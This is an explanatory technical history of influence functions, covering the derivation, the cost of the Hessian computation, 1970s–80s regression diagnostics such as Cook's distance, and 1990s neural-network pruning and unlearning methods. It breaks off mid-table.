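# Why influence functions were little used in machine learning before the 2010s and what changed

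## What an influence function computes and what it costs

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or slightly less. The estimate comes from the fitted model alone, without refitting it. Statisticians had influence functions by the 1970s and used them to find the observations on which a regression's result depended. Machine learning also involves fitting models to data, usually with far more data and far larger models, yet the field made little use of influence functions for about forty years. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wrote that the method had a rich history in statistics but had "not seen widespread use in machine learning", and listed only a few exceptions. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, date the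 return of interest to that paper. Explaining why the field went so long without influence functions, and what changed around 2017, depends on understanding what the calculation requires of both the computer and the model.

### Fitting a model

A training example, written z, is one item of the data from which a model learns. Often it is a pair: an image of a handwritten digit, say, and the digit it shows. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A straight line has two, its slope and its intercept, and a large neural network has billions. Let p stand for their number and θ for the whole list of them. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z, and the training loss is the average over all n examples:

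R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Fitting, or training, means searching for the parameters that make R as small as possible. Call these θ₀, the minimiser.

The gradient and the Hessian describe the training loss near θ₀. The gradient, ∇R, is a list of p slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. At a minimum, every slope is zero. The Hessian, H, is the p × p matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which slope i changes as parameter j increases, so the matrix describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction.

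In a convex training loss, as in a simple bowl, every local minimum is also a global one. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimiser. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into classes, has a strictly convex loss when it includes a penalty on large parameters, but neural networks do not have strictly convex losses.

The most direct way to measure what a training example contributed to a model is to delete the example, fit the model again and compare the two fits. This is called leave-one-out retraining. It gives an exact answer, but doing it for every example in a data set of 55,000 requires 55,000 further fits.

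### From one example's weight to the fitted parameters

The derivation replaces deletion, which is all or nothing, with a weight that can vary smoothly. Add a small extra weight ε to one example z, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new objective

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original problem, so θ(0) = θ₀. We want the rate at which θ(ε) changes at ε = 0. Koh and Liang give the standard derivation, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues work through it line by line in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

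Since θ(ε) minimises the new objective, the gradient of that objective vanishes there:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

For small ε the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Write Δ for the difference θ(ε) − θ₀, and replace each gradient by its value at θ₀ plus its rate of change times Δ. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and it gives

∇R(θ₀) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ₀)] Δ ≈ 0,

where ∇²L(z, θ₀) is the matrix of second derivatives for the single example z. Two terms now drop out. The first, ∇R(θ₀), is zero because θ₀ minimises the original training loss. The product of ε ∇²L(z, θ₀) and Δ is negligible, because Δ is itself about as small as ε and the product is therefore of order ε². What remains is H Δ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ₀). Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the parameters:

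dθ/dε at ε = 0 equals −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which moving the parameters changes the loss on z fastest. If the model fits z so well that this gradient is zero, the example has no influence. The inverse Hessian then rescales the movement. It shrinks the movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because even a small shift there would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, and magnifies it in flat directions.

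Usually one cares less about the parameters than about what the model does with them, for instance its loss on a test point, an example that played no part in the fitting. The chain rule supplies this. Multiply the test point's gradient by the rate at which the parameters move:

influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The superscript ᵀ turns the first list of numbers from a column into a row, so that the product is a single number. A positive value means that extra weight on z raises the test loss, so Zhu and Cangelosi call such an example harmful to the prediction; a negative value marks a helpful one. Some writers, including Mucsányi and colleagues, drop the minus sign so that helpful examples score high. Without H⁻¹, the formula would only measure how well two gradients line up. Koh and Liang show on a digit-recognition task that this cruder measure of similarity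 wrongly rates every training image with the test image's label as helpful.

### Removal as a change of weight

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the training loss, so setting ε = −1/n removes z from it. The remaining n − 1 examples are still weighted by 1/n rather than 1/(n − 1). Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this changes the objective only by a constant factor, which does not move the minimum. Deleting z therefore changes the parameters by an estimated −1/n times the influence, or (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

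This last step is an approximation, because the formula gives the slope at ε = 0 and removal requires a finite change in ε, over which the slope is treated as constant. For example, fitting a single value θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising the average of half the squared distance to them gives their mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence is 6 and the predicted effect of removal is −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The whole discrepancy comes from the ε² term dropped above. Removing one of five examples also removes a fifth of the curvature, and dividing −1.2 by the remaining 0.8 gives −1.5. The relative error shrinks as the data set grows, and with 500 numbers it would be about 0.2 per cent of the true change.

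### Where the assumptions enter

Koh and Liang state three assumptions, each used in a particular step of their derivation: the loss has second derivatives, the training loss is strictly convex, and training has reached the minimum.

The Taylor expansion uses the Hessian, so the loss must have second derivatives. Some common models don't meet this requirement. The support vector machine, a classifier that preceded deep learning, uses a loss with a corner, where its derivative is undefined, and many neural networks contain units whose output has a similar corner.

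Strict convexity guarantees that the reweighted objective has at most one minimiser, so θ(ε) can be written as a function of ε. The derivation also inverts H, which requires slightly more than strict convexity, though the usual statement is loose about this. The function x⁴, for example, is strictly convex, but its second derivative at its minimum is zero and has no inverse. The Hessian must be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, and Koh and Liang include this in the same assumption. Trained neural networks often violate it. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found directions of clear downward curvature in a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, whose Hessian had a smallest eigenvalue of about −5.

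The assumption that training has finished removes ∇R(θ₀). If training stops early, that term remains and moves the parameters by −H⁻¹ ∇R(θ₀), whichever example one deletes. Further training would have produced this movement anyway. Bae and colleagues reasonably regard this part of the change as a nuisance, because a figure that mostly reflects unfinished training doesn't help someone who wants to know what an example contributed.

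The formula needs less convexity than the textbook derivation suggests. Schioppa and colleagues prove that an invertible Hessian at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is enough. Near that point, the reweighted objective then has exactly one stationary point, and the usual formula gives the rate at which it moves. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for local minima through the implicit function theorem, which says when an equation defines one quantity as a smooth function of another. The formula therefore still applies to a neural network at a stationary point where the Hessian is invertible, but it may not match the result of leave-one-out retraining. Retraining to completion must reach the single minimum of a strictly convex problem, but a non-convex problem may have many minima, and Schioppa and colleagues stress that retraining is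 not guaranteed to end at the one the formula describes.

### The direct cost

H⁻¹ is the only part of the formula that takes a lot of computation. Forming the Hessian requires computing p² second derivatives for each of n examples and averaging them, which takes on the order of np² operations. Inverting a p × p matrix by standard methods takes on the order of p³ more, so Koh and Liang give the total for the direct calculation as np² + p³. Storing the matrix takes p² numbers. Doubling the number of parameters therefore quadruples the memory and multiplies the work of inversion by eight.

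The table assumes 4 bytes for each number and ignores the symmetry of the matrix, which could at best halve the storage.

| Parameters (p) | Entries in the Hessian (p²) | Memory | Operations to invert (p³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 400 bytes | 1,000 |
| 7,840 | about 61 million | about 250 MB | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 4 TB | 10¹⁸ |
| 25 million | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 petabytes | about 1.6 × 10²² |
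| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 4 exabytes | 10²⁷ |

The first row shows the scale of problem for which influence functions were developed. Koh and Liang cite a statistical study from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters, for which np² + p³ comes to 3,400 operations.

The second row is their own logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, with one parameter for each pairing of 784 pixels with 10 digits. With 55,000 training examples, forming the Hessian takes about 3.4 × 10¹² operations, roughly seven times as many as inverting it. Whether this is practical depends heavily on the processors available in a given decade. Both steps would take under seven minutes at ten billion operations a second, but about 45 days at a million.

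As networks grow, the full Hessian becomes too large for any plausible machine to store. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the Hessian of a simple network with a million parameters takes up 4 terabytes. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) described an image-recognition network with fewer than 25 million parameters, a number they presented as economical. Its full Hessian would fill about 2.5 petabytes, while its gradient fits in 100 megabytes. Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, observes that even the largest data centres could not store the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters.

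These figures apply to computing H⁻¹ in full, but the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient, which is a list of p numbers. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to multiply a network's Hessian by a vector without writing the Hessian down, and an iterative solver can use such products to compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, still use Pearlmutter's method to study the curvature of image networks, because the matrix itself is too large to store. The method saves an enormous amount of memory, but how much time it saves is less certain. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* puts the solver's work at order np² unless one accepts further approximations, so the computation could still take a very long time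 for a large network.

### Three explanations for the delay

The history of neural networks casts doubt on computation as the main obstacle to using influence functions. If it was, they should have appeared early for small models and spread to larger ones as soon as someone found a faster calculation. Rahimi notes that networks once had only hundreds or thousands of parameters, and that researchers did then invert the Hessian to make training converge faster. A network with 1,000 parameters has a Hessian of 4 megabytes. Pearlmutter's method, which made the calculation faster, was already 23 years old when Koh and Liang used it.

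Another possible explanation is that researchers avoided influence functions because the models they cared about, whatever their size, broke the method's assumptions. If so, we would expect researchers to have used influence functions all along for logistic regression and other smooth, convex methods, but for neural networks only after someone showed that the estimates were still useful.

Koh and Liang name both of these obstacles in their introduction, but they omit a third, which is that few people in machine learning wanted the answer. A statistician with 24 observations may well want to know whether one of them decides the result, while an engineer with 55,000 images and a good test score may never think to ask. If lack of demand held influence functions back, machine learning researchers should have left them unused even where they took little computation and their assumptions held,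 and should have adopted them after a change in what they wanted to know about their models.

More than one of these explanations may be true, and different obstacles may have mattered in different parts of the field. The explanations are easiest to tell apart in small, convex models. By 2000, an ordinary logistic regression with a few hundred parameters met every assumption in the derivation, and its Hessian took up less than a megabyte, so neither the computation required nor the kind of model can explain why influence functions were neglected there.

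## Influence diagnostics in regression, 1972 to 1982

The statisticians who developed influence functions also worked with small, smooth, convex models, but they used the method readily. Some came to it by studying how an estimate behaves when part of the data is wrong, which they did by differentiating the estimate. Others came to it by using matrix algebra to calculate exactly how deleting one row of data changes a regression.

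### Robust estimation and the influence curve

Robust statistics looks for estimates that a few bad values cannot ruin. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, argued for it by collecting figures on how often ordinary data contain gross errors, such as wrong decimal points and copying mistakes. A spot check of medical data at one clinic found 8 to 12 per cent gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found that 5 per cent were certainly wrong and another 2 per cent suspect. Hampel thought 5 to 10 per cent was typical. He also saw a growing danger in computers processing data that no competent statistician had looked at.

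The influence curve, the subject of Hampel (1974), measures how much damage one value can do. Let F be the distribution of the data and T(F) the estimate computed from it. Replace a small fraction t of the data with observations that all have the value x. The influence curve is the rate at which the estimate then changes:

IC(x) = limit, as t goes to 0, of [T((1 − t)F + t δₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where δₓ is the distribution with all its mass at x. Lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, work through the calculation for the mean. If F has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx, so the influence curve is x − μ. This has no upper limit, and a bad value twice as far from the mean does twice the damage. The median's curve is bounded. It equals 1/(2f) for every x above the median and −1/(2f) for every x below it, where f is the density of the data at the median. For a standard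 normal distribution those values are about 1.25 and −1.25. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have mean 4 and median 3. If someone mistypes the 10 as 1,000, the mean rises to 202 and the median is still 3.

When F is the data set itself, Hampel's curve gives the same number as the influence function, which for the value 10 was 6. But Hampel used the curve for a different purpose, which was to see from its whole shape which estimators are safe. Peter Huber's estimator, for example, treats values near the centre as the mean does but caps the influence of any value beyond a chosen distance. It gives some protection even when the statistician doesn't know which values are wrong. Hampel added that a computer program should report the outliers separately, but the protection did not depend on anyone reading the report.

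Louis Jaeckel reached the same derivative in a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum. He started from the jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty of a result by leaving out each observation in turn and measuring how much the recomputed results vary. His version, the infinitesimal jackknife, instead changes each observation's weight by an infinitesimal amount. For the mean of the same five numbers, the influences are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. Their squares add up to 50, and dividing by n² = 25 gives an estimated variance of 2 for the mean, compared with 2.5 from the ordinary jackknife. The method computes an influence for every observation but uses them only in this sum of squares.

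### Deleting one row from a regression

Linear regression predicts a quantity y from one or more explanatory variables by choosing the p coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. Let X be the table of explanatory variables, with one row per observation and a column of ones for the intercept. Let xᵢ be the ith row of X, written as a column. The fitted coefficients are b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The residual eᵢ is the observed yᵢ minus the fitted value ŷᵢ.

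The leverage of observation i is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

If yᵢ rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the ith fitted value rises by the leverage hᵢ. Leverage depends only on the explanatory variables. It lies between 0 and 1, and the n leverages add up to p when no column of X is redundant. For a straight line, hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of x. Points far from the mean along the x-axis therefore have high leverage.

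Measuring the effect of every deletion seems to require n + 1 regressions, one on the full table and one without each row. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, raised this objection to his own proposal and answered it with a known identity for the inverse of XᵀX after the removal of a row. A short argument leads to the same result. Delete row i, fit the line again, and call its prediction at the missing position ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎. Now put the row back with ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ in place of its real y-value. The restored point lies exactly on the new line, so the line does not move. Changing the value from ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ to the real yᵢ then restores the original fit, and by the definition of leverage it moves the fitted value by hᵢ times the change:

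ŷᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = hᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎).

Rearranged, this says that yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The error on a row that the regression has not seen is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. The same reasoning gives the change in the coefficients:

b₍₋ᵢ₎ − b = −(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

Every term on the right comes from the fit to the full table, so one fit gives the exact result of every deletion. Once (XᵀX)⁻¹ is known, computing each leverage takes on the order of p² operations. Computing all n leverages takes on the order of np² operations, about as many as forming XᵀX.

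The influence function gives the same expression except for the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for row i is −xᵢeᵢ and the Hessian is XᵀX/n, so the predicted effect of deleting the row is −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ. In the earlier example, the mean of five numbers, every observation has leverage 1/5, so dividing the first-order estimate by 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 gave the exact answer.

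Cook combined the changes in all the coefficients into a single number, now known as Cook's distance:

Dᵢ = (b₍₋ᵢ₎ − b)ᵀ XᵀX (b₍₋ᵢ₎ − b) / (p s²) = eᵢ² hᵢ / [p s² (1 − hᵢ)²],

where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. The numerator of the first form is the sum of the squared changes in all n fitted values. Cook took the scale from the confidence region, the set of coefficient values reasonably compatible with the data. If Dᵢ equals the median of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom, deleting row i moves the estimate to the edge of the 50 per cent confidence region. For an uncomplicated analysis, Cook wanted every deletion to leave the estimate well inside the 10 per cent region.

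Before Cook's distance, analysts had to weigh two numbers for each row: its leverage and its studentized residual, which is the residual divided by its standard error. Cook showed how hard this is with four invented observations. Their studentized residuals were 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196, and their leverages were 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Most people would probably pick out the last one, but all four have the same Cook's distance. According to Cook, two of them could be outliers in y, while the other two may matter only because of where they lie among the explanatory variables.

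### Five points

An example data set has five points: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (10, 5). The first four lie exactly on the line y = x, and the fifth lies far below it. The line fitted to all five is y = 1.4 + 0.4x, with s² = 2/3.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance | Slope without the point | First-order estimate of that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.8 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
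| (2, 2) | −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.389 | 0.392 |
| (3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.410 | 0.408 |
| (4, 4) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| (10, 5) | −0.4 | 0.92 | 17.25 | 1.000 | 0.448 |

An analyst who looked only at the residuals would suspect (4, 4), which has the largest. The point (10, 5) has a leverage of 0.92, so the line passes close to it and its residual is small. Cook's distance identifies (10, 5) as influential. Deleting it moves the estimate to the edge of the 98 per cent confidence region and raises the slope from 0.4 to 1.0.

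The influence function predicts that the slope will rise by only 0.048, while the true change is 0.6. The prediction is too small because it omits the factor 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5. For (1, 1), it predicts a fall of 0.048, so the two points would tie in a ranking by the size of their estimated effect on the slope.

Gradually lowering the weight of (10, 5) shows where the estimate fails. The slope is 0.444 at half weight and 0.651 at a tenth. More than half of the total change occurs as the last tenth of the weight is removed, which a derivative taken at full weight cannot capture. The average leverage is p/n, so the missing factor matters little when observations far outnumber parameters but a great deal when the two numbers are close. The same difficulty arises later with neural networks.

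### Logistic regression and the one-step approximation

The exact formula relies on the use of squared error. Logistic regression has no closed formula for its coefficients, so the usual algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly solves a weighted least-squares problem. In this problem, row i has weight wᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), where πᵢ is the current predicted probability that outcome i is a yes. Breheny points out in his regression lecture notes that exact deletion results would require n separate runs of this algorithm.

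Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, found a much cheaper way. Logistic fits are extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme explanatory values, he warned, so analysts needed diagnostics for them too. His one-step approximation starts from the coefficients fitted to all the data, deletes row i and takes a single step of the algorithm instead of running it to the end. The change in the coefficients is then approximately

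−(XᵀWX)⁻¹ xᵢ (yᵢ − πᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = wᵢ xᵢᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹xᵢ,

where W is the diagonal matrix of the weights. This is the least-squares formula with weights added. As Rodríguez explains in his course notes, the standard formula for Cook's distance carries over in the same way. Every quantity in it is available once the ordinary fit has finished, and Pregibon called the diagnostics "free for the asking" in a well-designed program.

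In least squares, a single step reaches the exact answer because the curvature of the loss is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, the curvature changes with the coefficients, so the step is only approximate. Suppose two of ten patients recover and the model has one parameter, the log-odds of recovery. The fitted value is ln(2/8) = −1.39. Deleting one of the recovered patients makes it ln(1/8) = −2.08, a change of −0.69. The one-step approximation gives a change of −0.56, and the influence function gives −0.50. If only one patient recovers and that patient is deleted, no recoveries remain and the fitted log-odds go to minus infinity, but the one-step approximation gives a change of only −1.11. Breheny notes that the approximation is usually good but can be far off for a very influential point.

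After Pregibon, other statisticians extended case deletion to wider families of models in 1984 and 1985. The manual page *Regression Diagnostics*, for the statistics package SAS, lists one-step measures based on the same idea as Cook's distance. Anyone who could fit a small logistic regression in the 1980s, including people in machine learning, could therefore estimate the effect of each row with little extra computation.

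### What analysts used the diagnostics for

The data sets in this literature were small enough to fit on a page. In 1977, Cook used as one of his examples J. W. Longley's well-known 1967 table, which related total employment in the United States to six economic variables over the 16 years from 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest Cook's distance was 1951, at 0.61. The largest studentized residual belonged to 1956 and the largest leverage to 1962, so an analyst using either measure alone would not have singled out 1951. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

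As that remark shows, the calculation identified a row, and the analyst then used outside knowledge to decide what was unusual about it. The row might contain a copying error or come from a year in which the economy worked differently. Cook's other example, with 13 observations and four explanatory variables, had no worrying rows, since deleting even the most influential one moved the estimate only to the edge of the 10 per cent confidence region. He recommended that every multiple regression program offer a table of the studentized residual, the ratio hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) and the distance for each row, which a person can read through when there are 16 rows.

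In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) stated the worry behind this work, that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables. Their example came from the Florida Area Cumulus Experiment, a test of cloud seeding. Anyone using such an experiment to decide whether seeding increases rainfall needs to know whether the answer depends on a single day's weather. Koh and Liang cite this small study. With 10 parameters and 24 observations, the average leverage is about 0.42 (10/24). At that leverage, a first-order estimate captures only 58 per cent of the change caused by deleting a case, so statisticians with data on this scale had good reason to prefer the exact formula.

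In the same year, David Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch published a book of regression diagnostics, many of them based on deletion. Their measure DFFITS is the change in a row's fitted value from deleting that row, divided by an estimate of that value's standard error. Cook (1986) observes in *Assessment of Local Influence* that they estimated the error standard deviation without the deleted row, so the scaling differs from row to row. In the five-point example, the regression fits the four points other than (10, 5) perfectly, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and DFFITS for (10, 5) is infinite. Cook and Weisberg (1982) wrote a monograph on influence diagnostics, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, and the subject became ordinary teaching material. Shalizi (2015) covers leverage, Cook's distance and the removal of more than one point in *Lecture 20* of a regression course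 at Carnegie Mellon.

None of the three obstacles applied to these analysts. The diagnostics required little computation, and the models met the assumptions. The analysts also wanted to know whether they could trust a coefficient, because it meant something to them, such as the effect of cloud seeding on rain.

### Masking and local influence

Deleting one row at a time can miss outliers that occur together, a problem statisticians call masking. Adding a second copy of (10, 5) to the five points gives a fitted line with a slope of 0.375. Deleting either copy raises the slope only to 0.4, because the other copy still holds the line down, but deleting both raises it to 1.0. Each copy has a Cook's distance of 0.07, compared with 17.25 for the single point before the copy was added. The largest Cook's distance is now 0.61, for (1, 1), which is one of the four good points on the line y = x.

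Deleting groups of rows is the obvious remedy for masking, but the number of groups grows quickly. A table of 24 rows has 276 pairs and 42,504 groups of five, and a data set of 55,000 examples has about 1.5 billion pairs. Cook wrote in 1986 that methods for deleting groups were neither easy to implement nor well understood. Masking is probably also more common in large data sets, where an unusual example is more likely to have near copies.

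Cook proposed local influence as an alternative to deletion. It measures the effect of small changes to the weights of all the rows at once. He argued that deletion treats a row as either fully reliable or worthless, when an analyst may only suspect that it is somewhat noisier than the others. He compared two cases with the same Cook's distance, and the formulas for them imply leverages of 0.95 and 0.01. His measure of sensitivity to a slight change of weight was nearly 400 times as large for the low-leverage case. The high-leverage case behaves like the point (10, 5) above, where the fit hardly moves until most of the point's weight is removed.

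Local influence uses the same derivative with respect to the weights as the influence function, but Cook did not present it as a continuation of Hampel's work. He wrote that for diagnostics the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help". An analyst who started from the curve had to derive it, choose one of several finite-sample versions and decide how to reduce the result to one number. Cook thought this obscured the problem even in linear regression.

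His method finds the combination of weight changes that moves the fit fastest. He recommended it as a fairly easy way to find groups of rows that need attention, but it does not always overcome masking. For the six points above, the combination consists mostly of (1, 1) and (4, 4) and gives almost no weight to the two copies of (10, 5). Together the copies pull the line so close to themselves that their residuals are small, and a slight change in either one's weight hardly affects the fit.

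## Removing examples from small neural networks, 1991 to 2004

In the 1990s, several neural network researchers worked out how to estimate the effect of removing a training example on a trained network. They rarely used the term "influence function" and wrote instead of retraining a network, unlearning an example or withdrawing one from the training set. They tested the estimate on tiny networks, often with fewer than 50 parameters, or weights, and fewer than 300 training examples. The Hessian of such a small network took little computation. The estimate was harder to make for networks than for linear regression because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights and its training loss may have many minima.

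### Retraining after a small change in the data

*A Fast Procedure for Retraining the Multilayer Perceptron* (Bishop, 1991) presents a way to adjust an already trained network to a small change in its training data. A multilayer perceptron, the standard network of the period, passes its inputs through successive layers of simple units. Bishop was motivated by a manufacturing problem. When a factory mass-produces a device controlled by such a network, each copy may need slightly different settings, and training a new network for every copy would take too long.

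The influence function is the solution to a special case of this problem. If a slight change to the data gives the training loss a small gradient v at the trained weights, the minimum moves by about −H⁻¹v, where H is the Hessian of the loss. When the change is to give one example slightly more weight, v is that example's gradient times the extra weight, and the formula gives the influence function. Bishop considered a different change, the recalibration of a controller, but both calculations require the inverse Hessian.

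In linear regression the Hessian is XᵀX/n. In a multilayer network it is harder to compute, because the effect of one weight depends on the values of others. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing a network's gradient, works backwards from the output layer. In the same paper Bishop extended it to compute every entry of the Hessian exactly. His *Exact Calculation of the Hessian Matrix for the Multilayer Perceptron* (1992) gave a version for feed-forward networks with any arrangement of connections. There he listed four uses for the result: setting the penalty on large weights, putting error bars on a network's outputs, removing unneeded weights, and fast retraining. He did not mention finding the examples on which a network most depends.

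### Removing weights instead of examples

Pruning, the removal of unneeded weights, led researchers to compute inverse Hessians for much larger networks. A network with too many weights can fit the noise in its training data, so a smaller one may predict better. In 1990, Yann Le Cun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed Optimal Brain Damage, a method that removes the weights whose removal would raise the training loss least. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so moving the weights by Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian. Le Cun and his co-workers simplified this by treating H as diagonal. Setting a weight w to zero then raises the loss by about ½hw², where h is that weight's entry on the diagonal.

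Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes a weight and adjusts all the others to compensate as well as possible. The loss then rises by w²/(2k), where w is the removed weight and k is its diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. For example, suppose two weights both equal 1, and their Hessian has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.9 in the entry that links them. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that removing the first weight will raise the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also increases the second weight by 0.9, so the loss rises by only 0.095.

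Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in every Hessian they examined. They tried the methods on a network with nine weights that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon removed the right weight from every trained network, and in the case they illustrated, further training could not repair the other methods' mistakes. On three standard classification problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without hurting their accuracy. In their largest test, they reduced a version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its error on test data also fell.

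A full Hessian for 5,546 weights has about 31 million entries, or 123 MB at 4 bytes each. To make it easier to invert, Hassibi and Stork dropped part of it. Let gᵢ be the list of derivatives of the network's output on example i, one for each weight, and let eᵢ be the residual. With half the squared error as the loss, example i contributes

gᵢgᵢᵀ − eᵢSᵢ

to the Hessian, where Sᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps gᵢgᵢᵀ and drops eᵢSᵢ. In a linear model Sᵢ is zero, so nothing is lost. In a network the dropped part is small if the residuals are small.

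Another advantage of the approximation is that its curvature cannot be negative, unlike that of a network's full Hessian, because the curvature of each gᵢgᵢᵀ in any direction is a square. It can still be zero in some directions, in which case the matrix has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork therefore added a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to the diagonal, a step that later work on influence functions calls damping. They defended the approximation even when the residuals were not small, arguing that the dropped term would carry noise in the training data back into the pruning.

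With the second derivatives gone, the Hessian is an average of matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ, one per example, and its inverse can be built up an example at a time. If B is the current inverse, the next example changes it to

B − B gᵢgᵢᵀ B / (n + gᵢᵀ B gᵢ).

This update is a form of the matrix inversion lemma, the identity used to derive the regression formula for deleting a row. Each update takes on the order of p² operations, so one pass through n examples takes on the order of np², about as many as forming the matrix. Reversing two signs in the update removes an example. In 1993, Hassibi and Stork therefore already had the main ingredients of a fast estimate for the effect of removing a training example, but they used them to decide which weights to delete.

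### Linear unlearning

Hansen and Larsen (1996), in *Linear Unlearning for Cross-Validation*, considered removing examples to estimate how well a network would predict new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation does this by training the network n times, each time without one of the n examples, and averaging the errors on the examples left out. Hansen and Larsen proposed training the network once and estimating all n errors from the result.

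Their calculation begins with an expansion of the training loss around the fitted weights, as in the derivation of the influence function. Write A for the sum of gⱼgⱼᵀ over all n examples, which is n times the Gauss–Newton Hessian. Removing example i takes its gradient and also its curvature out of the loss. The minimum of the remaining loss is then at a distance

Δ = −(A − gᵢgᵢᵀ)⁻¹ gᵢeᵢ.

The influence function would use A⁻¹ here and ignore the curvature that leaves with the example. Keeping that curvature seems to require a new inverse for every example, but the matrix inversion lemma reduces the expression to

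Δ = −A⁻¹gᵢeᵢ / (1 − u), with u = gᵢᵀA⁻¹gᵢ.

The number u is the leverage of the example, with the derivatives gᵢ in place of a row of explanatory variables. The network's prediction for example i moves away from the observed value by eᵢu/(1 − u). Hansen and Larsen then estimated the new squared error from the slope of the squared error at the original fit. The slope is 2eᵢ, so the estimate is

eᵢ² + 2eᵢ × eᵢu/(1 − u) = eᵢ² (1 + u)/(1 − u).

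Averaging this over the examples gives the leave-one-out error.

They tested the method on sunspot numbers, a common benchmark for predicting a time series. The network had 12 inputs, 3 hidden units between the inputs and the output, and 209 training examples. Computing the leave-one-out error directly would mean training the network 209 more times.

The estimate requires inverting a small matrix only once. With every possible connection and a constant term for each unit, such a network has 43 weights, so the matrix has 1,849 entries. However, the goal was an accurate average, in which errors on individual examples can cancel. Finding out which examples matter requires accurate individual estimates.

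### Monari and Dreyfus's correction

Monari and Dreyfus (2000), in *Withdrawing an example from the training set*, objected that Hansen and Larsen's derivation was incorrect because its result was not exact even for a linear model. Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, made the same objection in a footnote. The error is in the last step above. In a linear model the shift Δ is exact, so the residual on the removed example becomes exactly eᵢ/(1 − u), and the squared error becomes eᵢ²/(1 − u)². Hansen and Larsen's straight-line estimate of the squared error leaves out the square of the change in the prediction.

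The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the squared residual. The values in the second column come from applying the influence function to the squared error in the same way. The values in the exact column are exact only for a linear model.

| Leverage u | Influence function, 1 + 2u | Hansen and Larsen, (1 + u)/(1 − u) | Exact, 1/(1 − u)² |
|---|---|---|---|
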